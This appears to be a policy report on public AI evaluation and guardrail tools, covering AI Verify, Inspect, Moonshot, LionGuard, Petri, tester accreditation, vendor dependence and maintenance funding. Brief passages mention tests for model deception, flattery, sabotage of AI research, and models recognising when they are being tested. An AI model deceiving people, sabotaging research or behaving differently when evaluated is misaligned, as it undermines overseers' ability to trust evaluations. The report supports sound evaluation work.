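| NIST's risk framework | Map 2: categorise the AI system | Explainability 2.1 |
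| NIST's risk framework | Measure 2: evaluate the system for trustworthy characteristics | Explainability 2.1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.6.1: set objectives and processes for responsible development | Explainability 2.1 |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Action MS-2.9-001, under Measure 2 | Explainability 2.2.1 |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Action MS-4.2-003, under Measure 4: gather feedback on how well the measurements work | Explainability 2.2.1 |
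| NIST's generative AI profile | Action MG-3.2-001, under Manage 3: manage risks from third parties | Explainability 2.2.1 |

A company with evidence for check 2.2.1 therefore has something relevant to three of NIST's suggested actions. It may still have more to do, because a match means only that the items are related. The 2025 crosswalk matches a single accountability check, 9.10.1, with 19 NIST actions, and one piece of evidence is unlikely to cover them all fully.

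*Explaining the Crosswalk*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), points out that the 2023 crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests. NIST's framework has no testing software, so there was nothing to match them with. For a lender, for example, the crosswalk covers policies on fairness but not the test of whether its model treats two groups differently. FPF adds that the test results can still help a company follow NIST's advice, such as comparing a system's performance across groups.

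Crosswalks also go out of date. The AI Verify Foundation published the ISO crosswalk as a draft for comment about a year before it updated AI Verify for generative AI. Three of the crosswalk's nine areas (AI policy, resources and the use of AI systems) match only items in section 12 of AI Verify, "Organisational Considerations". The current checklist and the 2025 NIST crosswalk have no section 12. A company using the current checklist would have to find new matches for those areas itself.

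AI Verify and the NIST guidance are both voluntary, so the 2025 crosswalk between them mostly saves work for companies that have chosen to follow both, or whose customers ask them to. The AI Verify Foundation says the crosswalk will make it easier for businesses to meet their "AI safety obligations" in Singapore and the United States, but "obligations" is too strong a word for voluntary guidance. NIST's posting of the crosswalk on its website is a limited endorsement. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, IMDA provided the crosswalk, and NIST staff check submissions against the site's posting requirements.

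Singapore has also used its software, Moonshot, to spread an industry test. The tool includes MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, so companies that use Moonshot can run the same prompts as companies that test without it.

### From a national guide to an ISO document

In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document on testing generative AI. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposal builds on AI Verify and IMDA's first Starter Kit. The proposal covers benchmarking and red teaming, and is meant to make results easier to repeat and compare.

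ISO lists the document as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft, so the final text could still change a lot. It is also a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. The published abstract covers test methods, the interpretation of results and documentation, but doesn't mention AI Verify or Moonshot.

That omission may help Singapore's approach spread. A German company could follow a procedure that began in Singapore while using British or commercial software. Any country or company with a competing tool would probably resist a standard that required Moonshot. But if the document succeeds, it will show that Singapore influenced how people test, not that they use its software.

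### Agreement among ten governments

The ten members of the international network of AI institutes have tried to agree on methods by writing guidance and testing systems together. In one joint exercise, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, they tested agents for problems such as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim as building better, shared ways to test agents.

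In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading, and nobody has to follow it. Its main recommendations are:

- Define what the test should measure, and why, before choosing a benchmark.
- Check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, and that models are unlikely to have trained on it.
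- Grade every model's answers by the same criteria.
- Compare automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.
- Start with small runs to find bugs, and keep full logs with the model version and settings.
- Report the uncertainty in the results.

The most specific advice concerns prompts. A tester who tries 20 prompts on a set of questions and reports the best score will probably overstate the model's ability, because the best score is partly luck. NAAIMES calls this kind of mistake one of the most common and consequential in such work. It recommends using two to five items for initial exploration, 70–80% of the items for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

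Splitting a benchmark this way makes the final score less precise. With 200 items, a tester might use four for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. If the model gets 60% right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way on 50 items, compared with seven on all 200. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of each set matters more. For a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on a different set of questions altogether.

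Two testers could also follow the guidance and get quite different scores. NAAIMES allows a tester who wants to know the most a model can do to use prompts that suit that model, while a tester comparing how well a particular prompt works on different models should keep the prompts and settings the same. If both record what they did, the guidance makes it easier to see why their scores differ.

The document doesn't cover how to design new tests, how to interpret results, red teaming, studies of how much AI helps people do harmful things, or tests of how models tend to behave. It also mostly leaves out agents, although the network has tested them jointly and plans to give them particular attention in its next guidance. An evaluator worried about an agent breaking into other companies' systems will find useful advice on logs and settings but little about that risk itself.

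According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They also thought report templates could help, but couldn't agree on how flexible the templates should be. Other open questions included how to test whole AI systems, how much information to publish, and whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured trait could cause harm.

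According to UK AISI, individual members had proposed answers to some of these questions by July. The French institute suggested that evaluators with limited money first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency, except about details that could help someone cause harm or contaminate a test. Each position is the member's own and doesn't bind the other nine. The best-practice document still leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

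The network's guidance clearly shows American influence. The document builds mainly on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks, and CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting at which members discussed the topic. NIST says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. But the document also refers readers to British advice on getting the best performance from a model and to Singapore's first Starter Kit. It names Inspect and Moonshot as examples of suitable software. This advice is reasonable but not independent, because the publishers of both tools are from countries in the network.

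### Accrediting the testers

A company that wants an outside test of its chatbot may not know which testing firms are competent. EDB (2026) gives this as the reason for Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme and charges no application or accreditation fees.

The foundation evaluates firms that offer testing of generative AI applications as a service, and selling a testing product alone isn't enough. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it looks at five things:

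| Area | What the foundation checks |
|---|---|
| Technical ability | Whether the firm can provide the specific tests it claims to offer |
| Good standing | Its track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore |
| Finances | Whether the firm is financially sustainable |
| Operations | Whether it is ready and has enough capacity |
| Business scope | Whether its declared business matches what it can do |

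Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal. This gives the foundation a regular chance to update its requirements as testing methods change.

The first five firms, announced on 14 October 2026, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that the foundation recognises each firm only for specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne. A firm accredited to test a chatbot for data leaks may therefore not be accredited to test it for bias, so customers need to check which kinds of testing a firm's accreditation covers.

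The criteria published before the launch don't require firms to use Moonshot or any other government software, but they cite IMDA's first Starter Kit as an example of the guidelines the foundation checks a firm's tests against. A firm with good enough methods can apparently use its own platform, as many testers did in the earlier assurance pilot. The Starter Kit's procedure is therefore more likely than Moonshot to become a standard through this programme.

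The requirement to do business in Singapore limits how far the scheme can spread. A specialist firm abroad might test just as well but have no reason to meet that requirement for a single customer. The accreditation also doesn't guarantee that a tested application is safe or cover changes made to it after the test.

The criteria also don't show whether two accredited firms would find the same faults in the same product. The foundation could test this by giving all five firms an application with known faults and comparing their reports. If one firm found nine out of ten faults and another found three, customers would learn far more from that than from knowing both firms had passed the same check.

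Accreditation for AI in Britain has so far covered management standards. UKAS accredited BSI, the British standards organisation, to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A BSI certificate would show customers that a company manages its AI in an organised way, whereas Singapore's accredited testers report on a particular application. A well-managed company can still release a chatbot that gives bad advice, so certifying the company can't replace testing the application.

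### Does any rule require these tools?

AISI requires Inspect only for its own collection. The network's guidance, the ISO abstract and Singapore's published accreditation criteria require no particular tool. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say Inspect "could become" the industry standard, which suggests that it wasn't the standard in November 2026.

NAAIMES notes that the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for evaluations that are reproducible and have both internal validity (the test is sound) and external validity (its results apply to real conditions). A developer could try to meet those requirements with Inspect, but the software can't make unrealistic test questions valid.

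None of these documents identifies a law, procurement rule, or formal ISO or European standard that requires Inspect, Moonshot or AI Verify, but a government contract or a regulator's guidance for one industry could easily name one of these tools without any of the documents mentioning it.

### The case for one shared test, and the danger

Shared tools can make results easier to compare and prevent much repeated work. Abbas and colleagues say organisations waste computing power by running the same evaluations separately, and propose a shared database of trusted logs. An evaluator could then look up another organisation's result, check how it was produced, and spend the money saved on a test nobody had run.

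But the same researchers, who maintained Inspect Evals, warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure. If a test contains an error, every organisation that uses it may repeat the error. They also worry that "evaluation monocultures" could miss important abilities and that standardisation could discourage new methods.

Suppose five agencies need the same hacking test, each newly written version has a 10% chance of containing a serious bug, and separate teams don't make the same mistakes. These numbers are invented.

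| | Five separate versions | One shared version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one agency gets a wrong result | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all five get a wrong result | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number of agencies with a wrong result | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong results is the same, but a bug is much easier to notice with separate versions because one agency's score will usually differ from the others. With a shared version, all five scores would agree despite the bug.

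The table leaves out an advantage of sharing, which is that five agencies can check one version more thoroughly than each could check its own. If the extra checking reduced the chance of a bug to 2%, the average number of agencies with a wrong result would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Whether sharing is safer therefore depends on whether the agencies do the checking or each assume that another has done it.

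A second version is useful for comparison. Nobody would have noticed the large gap in GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo if the Inspect version had been the only one.

Evaluators have already given up some of this variety. Apollo Research and METR are both moving to Inspect, so a fault in it can now affect results that would previously have been an independent check.

Shared software may also lead evaluators to favour whatever it makes easy to test. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can easily score. AISI's standard for autonomous systems goes further and excludes tests that need manual grading. That makes sense for a collection that AISI has to run repeatedly on new models, but if everyone adopted the same rule, it would be harder to study questions such as whether a chatbot's advice leaves a patient more confused, which may require talking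 to patients.

There is no good evidence yet that other methods are disappearing. To find out, researchers could count how many published safety evaluations each year use human graders, human participants or software other than Inspect. A fall in those numbers would be a reason for funders to support other methods, even though it wouldn't prove that Inspect caused the fall.

For most tests, one shared version is probably good enough if people outside the original team check it. For tests that could delay a model's release or trigger new safeguards, governments should pay for a second version by a team that hasn't seen the first team's code. In the invented example, two independent versions would both contain a serious bug only 1% of the time. Exactly one would contain a serious bug 18% of the time, and a difference between the scores would often reveal it before anyone acted on the result.

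## Do public tools reduce dependence on AI vendors?

A buyer depends on a vendor when replacing it would be slow or costly. Public tools reduce this dependence a lot for the software that runs tests, but much less for the AI models that the software needs.

| Layer | What a public tool changes | What the user may still need from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | Inspect and Moonshot are free, and anyone may copy the code | Nothing, though somebody has to maintain the copy |
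| Models under test | The same test runs on rival models | Access to each model |
| Models that grade answers | The user can choose the grader | Often a commercial model, such as GPT-4o in Moonshot's example |
| Embeddings | GovTech supplies the LionGuard classifier that reads them | OpenAI's or Google's embedding service, except in the lite version |
| Cloud computing | The same code runs on a laptop, a private server or a rented one | Computing power for large tests |

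### Copying the software and comparing vendors

If AISI stopped publishing Inspect, users could keep and change their copies, just as the US institute copied and changed ETH Zurich's AgentDojo. But having a copy wouldn't give them engineers who understand the code. Apollo Research and METR used to rely on their own staff for their frameworks and now rely partly on Inspect's maintainers.

Inspect's common interface helps buyers more directly. Suppose a tax office has a chatbot built on one company's model, and an Inspect test with 300 real questions and approved answers. If the company raises its price, the office can run the same test on a rival's model and find out the same day whether it answers as well. Even if the office stays, it can negotiate better because it knows how well the alternative performs.

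GovTech describes its Sentinel guardrails as compatible with any language model, so an agency can replace the model behind its chatbot and keep the same filters.

There is no known published case of a public body switching or rejecting a vendor because of a test run with these tools. Agencies rarely explain their purchases in detail, so it may have happened without being reported. The nearest documented example is GovTech's choice of an embedding model for LionGuard 2. GovTech compared six models, three of them open, and chose a closed one from OpenAI, so a fair comparison can lead an agency to a vendor's closed model.

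### When a vendor retires a model

A vendor can also retire a model that an agency is happy with. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For models that had already shut down, an estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date.

Two people checked a sample and classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live product, so it doesn't follow that 82% of the applications broke. Kim's search may also have favoured late changes, because one of the search terms was "model_not_found", an error that mostly appears after a shutdown.

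The study covers open-source projects, not public agencies, but it helps test whether a common interface makes buyers independent of vendors. About 3% of the changes were in software that already sent its requests through such an interface. Of these, 70% came after the shutdown, compared with 72% of changes in software without one. Kim concludes that the interface made the fix smaller, but the median change added 20 lines with an interface and eight without, possibly because software that has one is more complicated. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model switched to a different company.

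Few of these developers seem to have had a test ready, since only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that show whether an update has made anything worse). A public framework makes such tests easier to build, but the agency has to write them before the vendor announces a shutdown.

Longer notice might also help. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days, and 89% of the moves away from its models came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and only 13% of the moves away from it came late. Leaving that service took more rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan, so the notice period probably explains only part of the gap. Still, it takes an agency little effort to ask for a year's notice in a contract.

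#### Graders and clouds

Retirement also affects the models that grade answers. Suppose an agency has 500 saved answers from its chatbot, and the old grader accepts 400 of them while its replacement accepts 380. The chatbot would appear to have become four percentage points worse even though only the grader changed. The agency can measure this effect by running both graders on the same answers, but only while the old one is still available. An agency can keep running a grader with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard 2, which Moonshot already uses.

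GovTech used three language models to label LionGuard 2's training data, and all three have been shut down or are scheduled to be. According to Kim's dates, Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku in February 2026, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June, and OpenAI scheduled o3-mini's shutdown for 23 October. GovTech still has the labels, but to label new slang it will probably have to choose new models and check their labels against people's again. The original check was small, so repeating it would take little work, but the new models might distinguish insults from grumbles differently.

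Cloud companies set their own timetables for retiring the models they host. Microsoft lists 16 October 2026 for OpenAI's o4-mini, a week before OpenAI's own date. Inspect makes it fairly easy to switch clouds because it uses Docker and Kubernetes for sandboxes, and both run on all the large clouds. But it can't reduce the computing power that a big test needs, and a closed model runs only where its developer allows.

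### LionGuard's three versions

LionGuard, the filter that Foo and Khoo started, is free to download for research, but its main version needs a vendor to produce embeddings for every message it checks, because the classifier reads embeddings rather than text. The sample code on LionGuard's demonstration page shows where each version gets its embeddings, and GovTech's download page lists the classifier sizes.

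| Version | Embedding model | Where the embedding model runs | Size of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | OpenAI's servers | 849,000 parameters |
| LionGuard 2.1 | Google's gemini-embedding-001 | Google's servers | 849,000 parameters |
| LionGuard 2 Lite | Google's EmbeddingGemma-300m | The user's own computer | 259,000 parameters |

An outage at OpenAI would stop LionGuard 2, and an application using it would then have to let messages through unchecked or refuse them all. An agency whose chatbot uses an Anthropic model would also come to depend on a second vendor by adding LionGuard 2. Version 2.1 gives developers a backup from another company.

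The lite version reduces dependence on vendors further. *embeddinggemma-300m*, an entry in AIKosh, India's government catalogue of AI models, describes the version's embedding model as open, with 300 million parameters. Once an agency has downloaded the model, Google can't switch that copy off, and the agency's messages stay on its own machines. But the agency still depends on Google for any improved version.

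Cost is a small part of the dependence on AI vendors. Google's embedding model cost $0.15 per million tokens when it became generally available, according to The Decoder's *Google’s gemini-embedding-001 text embedding model is now broadly available*. At that price, processing a million messages a month, averaging 50 tokens each, would cost $7.50.

### The accuracy lost by switching

Lower accuracy is a much bigger drawback. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on embeddings from each of the six models and tested it on the Singlish texts in RabakBench.

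| Embedding model | Open weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | No | 88.1 |
| Cohere multilingual v3.0 | No | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Yes | 61.4 |
| Cohere v4.0 | No | 61.1 |
| BGE-M3 | Yes | 51.9 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed 2.0 | Yes | 44.6 |

Even after retraining, the version using the best open model, Qwen3, therefore scored nearly 27 F1 points lower than the OpenAI version. About three-quarters of these texts are unsafe, so random flags would be right about three-quarters of the time. If the Qwen3 version's flags were at least that accurate, its F1 of 61.4 means that it missed about half of the unsafe texts. The OpenAI version missed at most 21%.

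A different cut-off might recover some of the loss. Parts of the published table also look wrong. The rows for Qwen3 and Cohere v3.0 have identical scores in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. On GovTech's internal test, Qwen3 scores 87.2 and OpenAI's model 77.0, although OpenAI's is the best according to the paper's text. Someone should rerun the comparison, with Google's two models added, before an agency rules out open embeddings. The published comparison includes neither Google model, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost with version 2.1 or the lite version.

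### What happens if the embedding model changes

Tan and colleagues warn that any update to OpenAI's embedding model may force them to retrain and retest LionGuard 2. Retraining is quick for GovTech, and new embeddings for the 26,207 training texts would cost about 40 cents at Google's price if the texts average 100 tokens. Checking that the new version still catches Singlish slurs would take far longer than retraining.

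Outside users are in a worse position because they can't retrain the classifier without GovTech's private training data. They would have to wait for GovTech to release a new one.

An old classifier would probably fail if it were given embeddings from a new model. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) measured this with successive releases of embeddings made from satellite data. A classifier scored 0.937 on the release it was built for and 0.061 on an earlier one. The classifier gave no warning because both releases use lists of 128 numbers. LionGuard 2 and 2.1 have classifiers of the same size, which suggests that they also accept lists of equal length. A developer who paired one of them with the wrong company's embeddings might therefore get meaningless scores that look normal.

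The satellite researchers also trained a small converter to translate old embeddings into new ones, which brought the score back up to 0.917. A converter like this might let outside users keep LionGuard 2 after OpenAI retires its embedding model. Someone would have to embed the same texts with both models before the old one shuts down, and also check the classifier's decisions, because a closer match to the real embeddings doesn't guarantee better accuracy. On 20 new sites, the converter whose output more closely matched the real embeddings gave an accuracy of 0.597, while another gave 0.784. Nobody knows yet whether conversion would work as well on Singlish.

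In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter, a simple classifier that recognises toxic comments from their embeddings, and then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update. The classifier's score fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. It was highly confident in 72% of its mistakes, so an operator who monitored only its confidence could easily miss the failure.

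The paper describes the noise as tiny, equivalent to turning each embedding by about one degree. Its own formula for random noise gives a much larger turn. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers produces a total shift of:

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

Since each embedding has a length of 1, that turns it by about 31 degrees. The result is therefore weak evidence about small updates. It is more relevant to replacing the whole model, though Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

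Vendors sometimes withdraw embedding models. Early in 2026, developers who called two of Google's older embedding models got "not found" errors. A reply in the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* confirmed that Google had deprecated both, and recommended the model that LionGuard 2.1 uses. According to posts in *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, OpenAI told customers in 2026 that it would retire text-embedding-3-small, then wrote again to say this was a mistake.

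LionGuard 2 uses the larger model in that family. Microsoft lists 15 April 2027, apparently as the date it will retire the model from its cloud. LionGuard's sample code calls OpenAI directly, so the date matters only to users who get the model through Microsoft.

### When AISI lost early access

AISI can test a model already on sale by paying for it like any other customer. Tests before release are more valuable, because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI can run them only when developers agree, and giving it a right of access would require legislation.

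On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

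Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Two days before Politico's report, it launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't submitted this model for testing either, the second time in a month it had not done so.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story about the Telegraph's report, says that developers may share models again but not whether AISI had received any.

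During those weeks, Inspect worked and AISI had the staff and the tests, but it lacked the models. In July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A foreign agency that relies on American developers therefore depends on the American government as well as the companies' goodwill.

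### What would reduce dependence further, and what it would cost

So far, public tools have mostly shifted dependence on AI vendors from the testing software to the models. Agencies could reduce the remaining dependence in at least three ways, each with drawbacks.

#### Open models for guardrails

GovTech had a promising alternative to OpenAI's embeddings. In an early trial on Singlish, its adapted version of Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 89.8 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, compared with 85.8 for a classifier built on OpenAI's embeddings. On GovTech's own test, LlamaGuard scored 82.1 and the OpenAI-based classifier scored 82.9.

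At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for the chip, the 16 hours of training would cost $32. Running such a big model on every message would cost more. The trial also didn't cover Chinese, Malay or Tamil. GovTech chose the cheaper and faster design, which is reasonable for a filter that many agencies share. The agency could still keep an adapted LlamaGuard ready in case OpenAI's service fails or changes.

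#### A legal right to test

Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to a model before they sell it in Britain, so AISI would no longer depend on invitations. But the law would take time to pass, and AISI would need enough staff and secure facilities to test every model the law covered without long delays. Developers might launch later in Britain or stop giving the informal help that a law can't easily compel.

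Such a law might not have solved the problem in September, because the request to withhold the models came from the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between obeying the British law and honoring that request. Britain could have kept the models off its market, but AISI still wouldn't have been able to test them. An agreement between the two governments would address that conflict more directly, although a later president could abandon it.

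#### Public computing capacity

A government with enough computing power of its own can run open-weight models without a cloud company's permission and keep an old grader or embedding model working for as long as it likes. As a rough indication of scale, Britain was putting £1.5 billion into computing in 2024, though that money was for all of government and academia, and AI testing needs only part of such capacity. The government would still have to buy the chips from private suppliers.

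A government can't run a closed model on its own computers unless the developer shares the weights. A tax office could probably build its chatbot on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the leading models. AISI can't accept that delay, because its job includes finding out what the newest models can do before the public gets them.

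## Who maintains the tools, and who pays?

An AI test can start giving different scores within months even if nobody edits it, because it depends on models, software libraries and online data that other people own and can change without telling the tester. Someone has to keep checking and repairing the test, and when the tool is free, no customer pays for that work.

### How a test goes out of date

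New models are one reason the tools need maintenance. AISI's change log for Inspect version 0.3.287, released on 31 October 2026, lists a fix for Claude models that the software didn't recognise. When an agent's tools changed, these models failed with an error that a tester would have seen.

Other changes produce no error. Suppose a test uses the first 100 rows of an online dataset, and the dataset's owner sorts the rows differently. The test still runs, but it now uses different questions, which could easily move the score by five percentage points. Someone comparing this year's model with last year's would attribute the difference to the model. Abbas and colleagues follow a rule that tests relying on online data must check that they can still reach it. This would catch a deleted dataset but could miss a re-sorted one.

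A test can also become less useful when models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in Petri, its tool for testing whether models deceive, flatter users or cooperate with harmful requests. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Developers keep changing both, so Dish probably needs regular updates too.

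Testers can slow the decay by freezing the version of every library they use. They can't freeze a closed model or a live website in the same way, and a frozen copy of Inspect would still have the bug with new Claude models.

Maintenance work grows with the number of tests. Suppose a collection has 200 tests and outside changes alter 2% of them each month, an invented rate. About four would be altered in the first month, and 43 after a year without repairs. Abbas and colleagues say people also have to repeat manual checks whenever they update a test. At their limit of $100 per check, running a sample of each of the 200 tests on one model would cost up to $20,000.

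### The budget for Inspect Evals

AISI employs engineers to work on Inspect, but in January 2025 it hired Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, to manage Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests. By September, Arcadia Impact had delivered work worth roughly £110,000 and had often also paid contractors from its own budget.

The collection had more than 90 tests by then. Arcadia asked AISI to fund the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5, but received funding for only 1.2. Arcadia blamed budget constraints and a new requirement to include 20% value-added tax in the contract's total. Under such a rule, a £60,000 contract leaves £50,000 for the work, and £10,000 goes back to the government.

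Arcadia aimed to give a first response to proposed code changes and deal with bug reports within three days. Based on past requests, it estimated that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering (apparently per week). The estimate didn't allow for growing demand or for urgent requests, some of which needed attention within about 24 hours. Arcadia expected to have fewer than 45 hours, so it asked private donors for $50,000.

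| September to November 2025 | AISI's contract alone | With the donors' $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £53,000 | £90,000 |
| Full-time equivalent staff | 1.2 | About 3.0 |

Arcadia raised the full amount, so donors covered about 41% of the planned budget for a collection that AISI had helped create and its staff used. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, gave the last $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000. Both wrote that a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn thought the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The staffing Arcadia wanted would have cost £90,000 a quarter, or £360,000 a year (roughly half a million dollars).

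This is a small sum for a government, and other public bodies besides AISI benefited. If all ten members of the international network of AI institutes had shared the cost, each would have paid £36,000 a year. But an institute has little reason to contribute when it can use the tests for free. This public-good problem, which discourages companies from building shared tools, can also discourage governments from maintaining them.

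Most of Arcadia's engineers were part-time contractors, several of them in Australia. Only the new technical lead, Jay Bailey, who had worked at AISI, planned to work 40 hours a week. Another engineer offered four to eight hours while contracting for Anthropic. This arrangement let Arcadia add hours quickly when it had money, but part-timers have little reason to turn down steadier work when the budget covers only three months.

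The appeal covered funding only until November 2025. Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards, wrote in an undated forum comment that Arcadia still ran it under contract to AISI but was restructuring, and that the outcome was uncertain. There is no clear public account of who runs the collection today or what AISI pays.

With the staff Arcadia wanted in September 2025, each full-time worker would have maintained about 30 tests. At that ratio, the 200 tests it had by June 2026 would need nearly seven full-time workers. Given that workload, the project's later decision to have authors keep new tests in their own code makes sense.

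### Five-week volunteers

Abbas and colleagues organise some of their volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with one project manager and five to ten engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer writes a plan for converting a published test to Inspect. The plan covers what the test includes, how it is scored and how the volunteer will check the results. The manager and another volunteer review it before coding starts, and later review the draft code. Volunteers also check each other's tests in pairs on part of the data. They finish by submitting the code with a report on its results.

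AISI paid for developing and maintaining the collection, while Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, supported the coordination of the cohorts.

Cohorts are a cheap way to add tests, but if eight volunteers each convert one, the maintainers have eight more to look after permanently once the five weeks end. People's reasons for helping may also favour new work over repairs. On Manifund, the crowdfunding site that Arcadia used, a software engineer asked for money to work on Inspect full time. The engineer's goals included adding tests, finding out whether this kind of work was a good fit, and building a career. Converting a well-known benchmark serves those goals better than repairing somebody else's broken test.

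Some volunteers stay. Matt Fisher started as a volunteer in July 2024 and became the project's main senior engineer in January 2025, when AISI's first contract began.

### Inspect's creator leaves government

In November 2024 J.J. Allaire, who had previously worked on the statistics program RStudio, was leading Inspect as a staff engineer at UK AISI. By June 2026 UK AISI was describing him as Inspect's creator and a "founder at Meridian Labs", a non-profit that works on AI evaluation. An older UK AISI home page credits the institute alone with creating Inspect, while newer UK AISI documentation names both the institute and Meridian as its developers.

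AISI still appears to control the code. The older page names AISI as Inspect's author and places the code in a British government account. Whoever runs such an account can decide who may approve changes, so AISI probably has the final say. AISI also has staff who work on the software. Its undated job advert, *Software Engineer*, lists Inspect among the projects of its Core Technology Team. It is less clear how AISI and Meridian divide the everyday work of approving changes.

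Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout with AISI and publishes it from its own account. If the two organisations disagreed, AISI could probably block a change to Inspect, while Meridian could release a version of Scout that AISI disliked. Both tools are open source, so either organisation could keep developing its own copy.

#### The transfer of Petri

Meridian took over development of Petri in May 2026. In a Petri test, one model acts as an auditor and simulates a situation for the model under test. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

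*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer on 8 May. Anthropic said it wanted to keep Petri independent of any AI company so that others would see its results as neutral. The transfer also ended AISI's awkward reliance on a tool from one of the companies whose models it tests.

Petri's independence depends partly on who funds Meridian and who sits on its board, and Anthropic named neither in its announcement. If Anthropic supplied most of Meridian's money, the transfer would change much less than it seems to. Meridian could settle the question by publishing the names of its funders and the amounts they give.

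Anthropic compares the move with its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. But the Linux Foundation is a large, long-established organisation that looks after many projects, while Meridian is much newer and may depend heavily on its founder.

### A foundation in Singapore, an agency in the United States

Singapore put AI Verify and Project Moonshot in the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA owns and companies can join. The foundation describes itself as an open-source community of AI owners, suppliers, users and policymakers. Its newer members include SmartOSC, which builds AI products for businesses, and Resorts World Sentosa, a casino resort.

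SmartOSC says it wants to contribute lessons from its customers' projects and help more companies adopt "industry-aligned" testing of agents. Members like SmartOSC can tell the foundation when a test doesn't suit a real product. But a company that sells AI systems also benefits from tests that are easy to pass, so "industry-aligned" could mean practical or lenient. IMDA's ownership should limit the members' influence, but it also leaves the foundation vulnerable to changes in IMDA's policy.

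NIST published Dioptra itself, so users know which agency to ask about a fault. However, Dioptra competes for money and staff with NIST's other work. Work inside an agency may also suffer when its leadership is unsettled, and the Associated Press reported that NIST's AI centre had no permanent leader in November 2026.

### Which tools are still active?

| Tool | Maintainer | Latest dated sign of work |
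|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs | Version 0.3.287, 31 October 2026 |
| LionGuard | GovTech | Version 2.1, available by June 2026 |
| Petri | Meridian Labs | Version 3.0, May 2026 |
| Project Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation | Five more tests in development, January 2026 |
| AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation | Checklist extended to generative AI, May 2025 |
| AgentDojo-Inspect | NIST | Catalogue entry, March 2025 |
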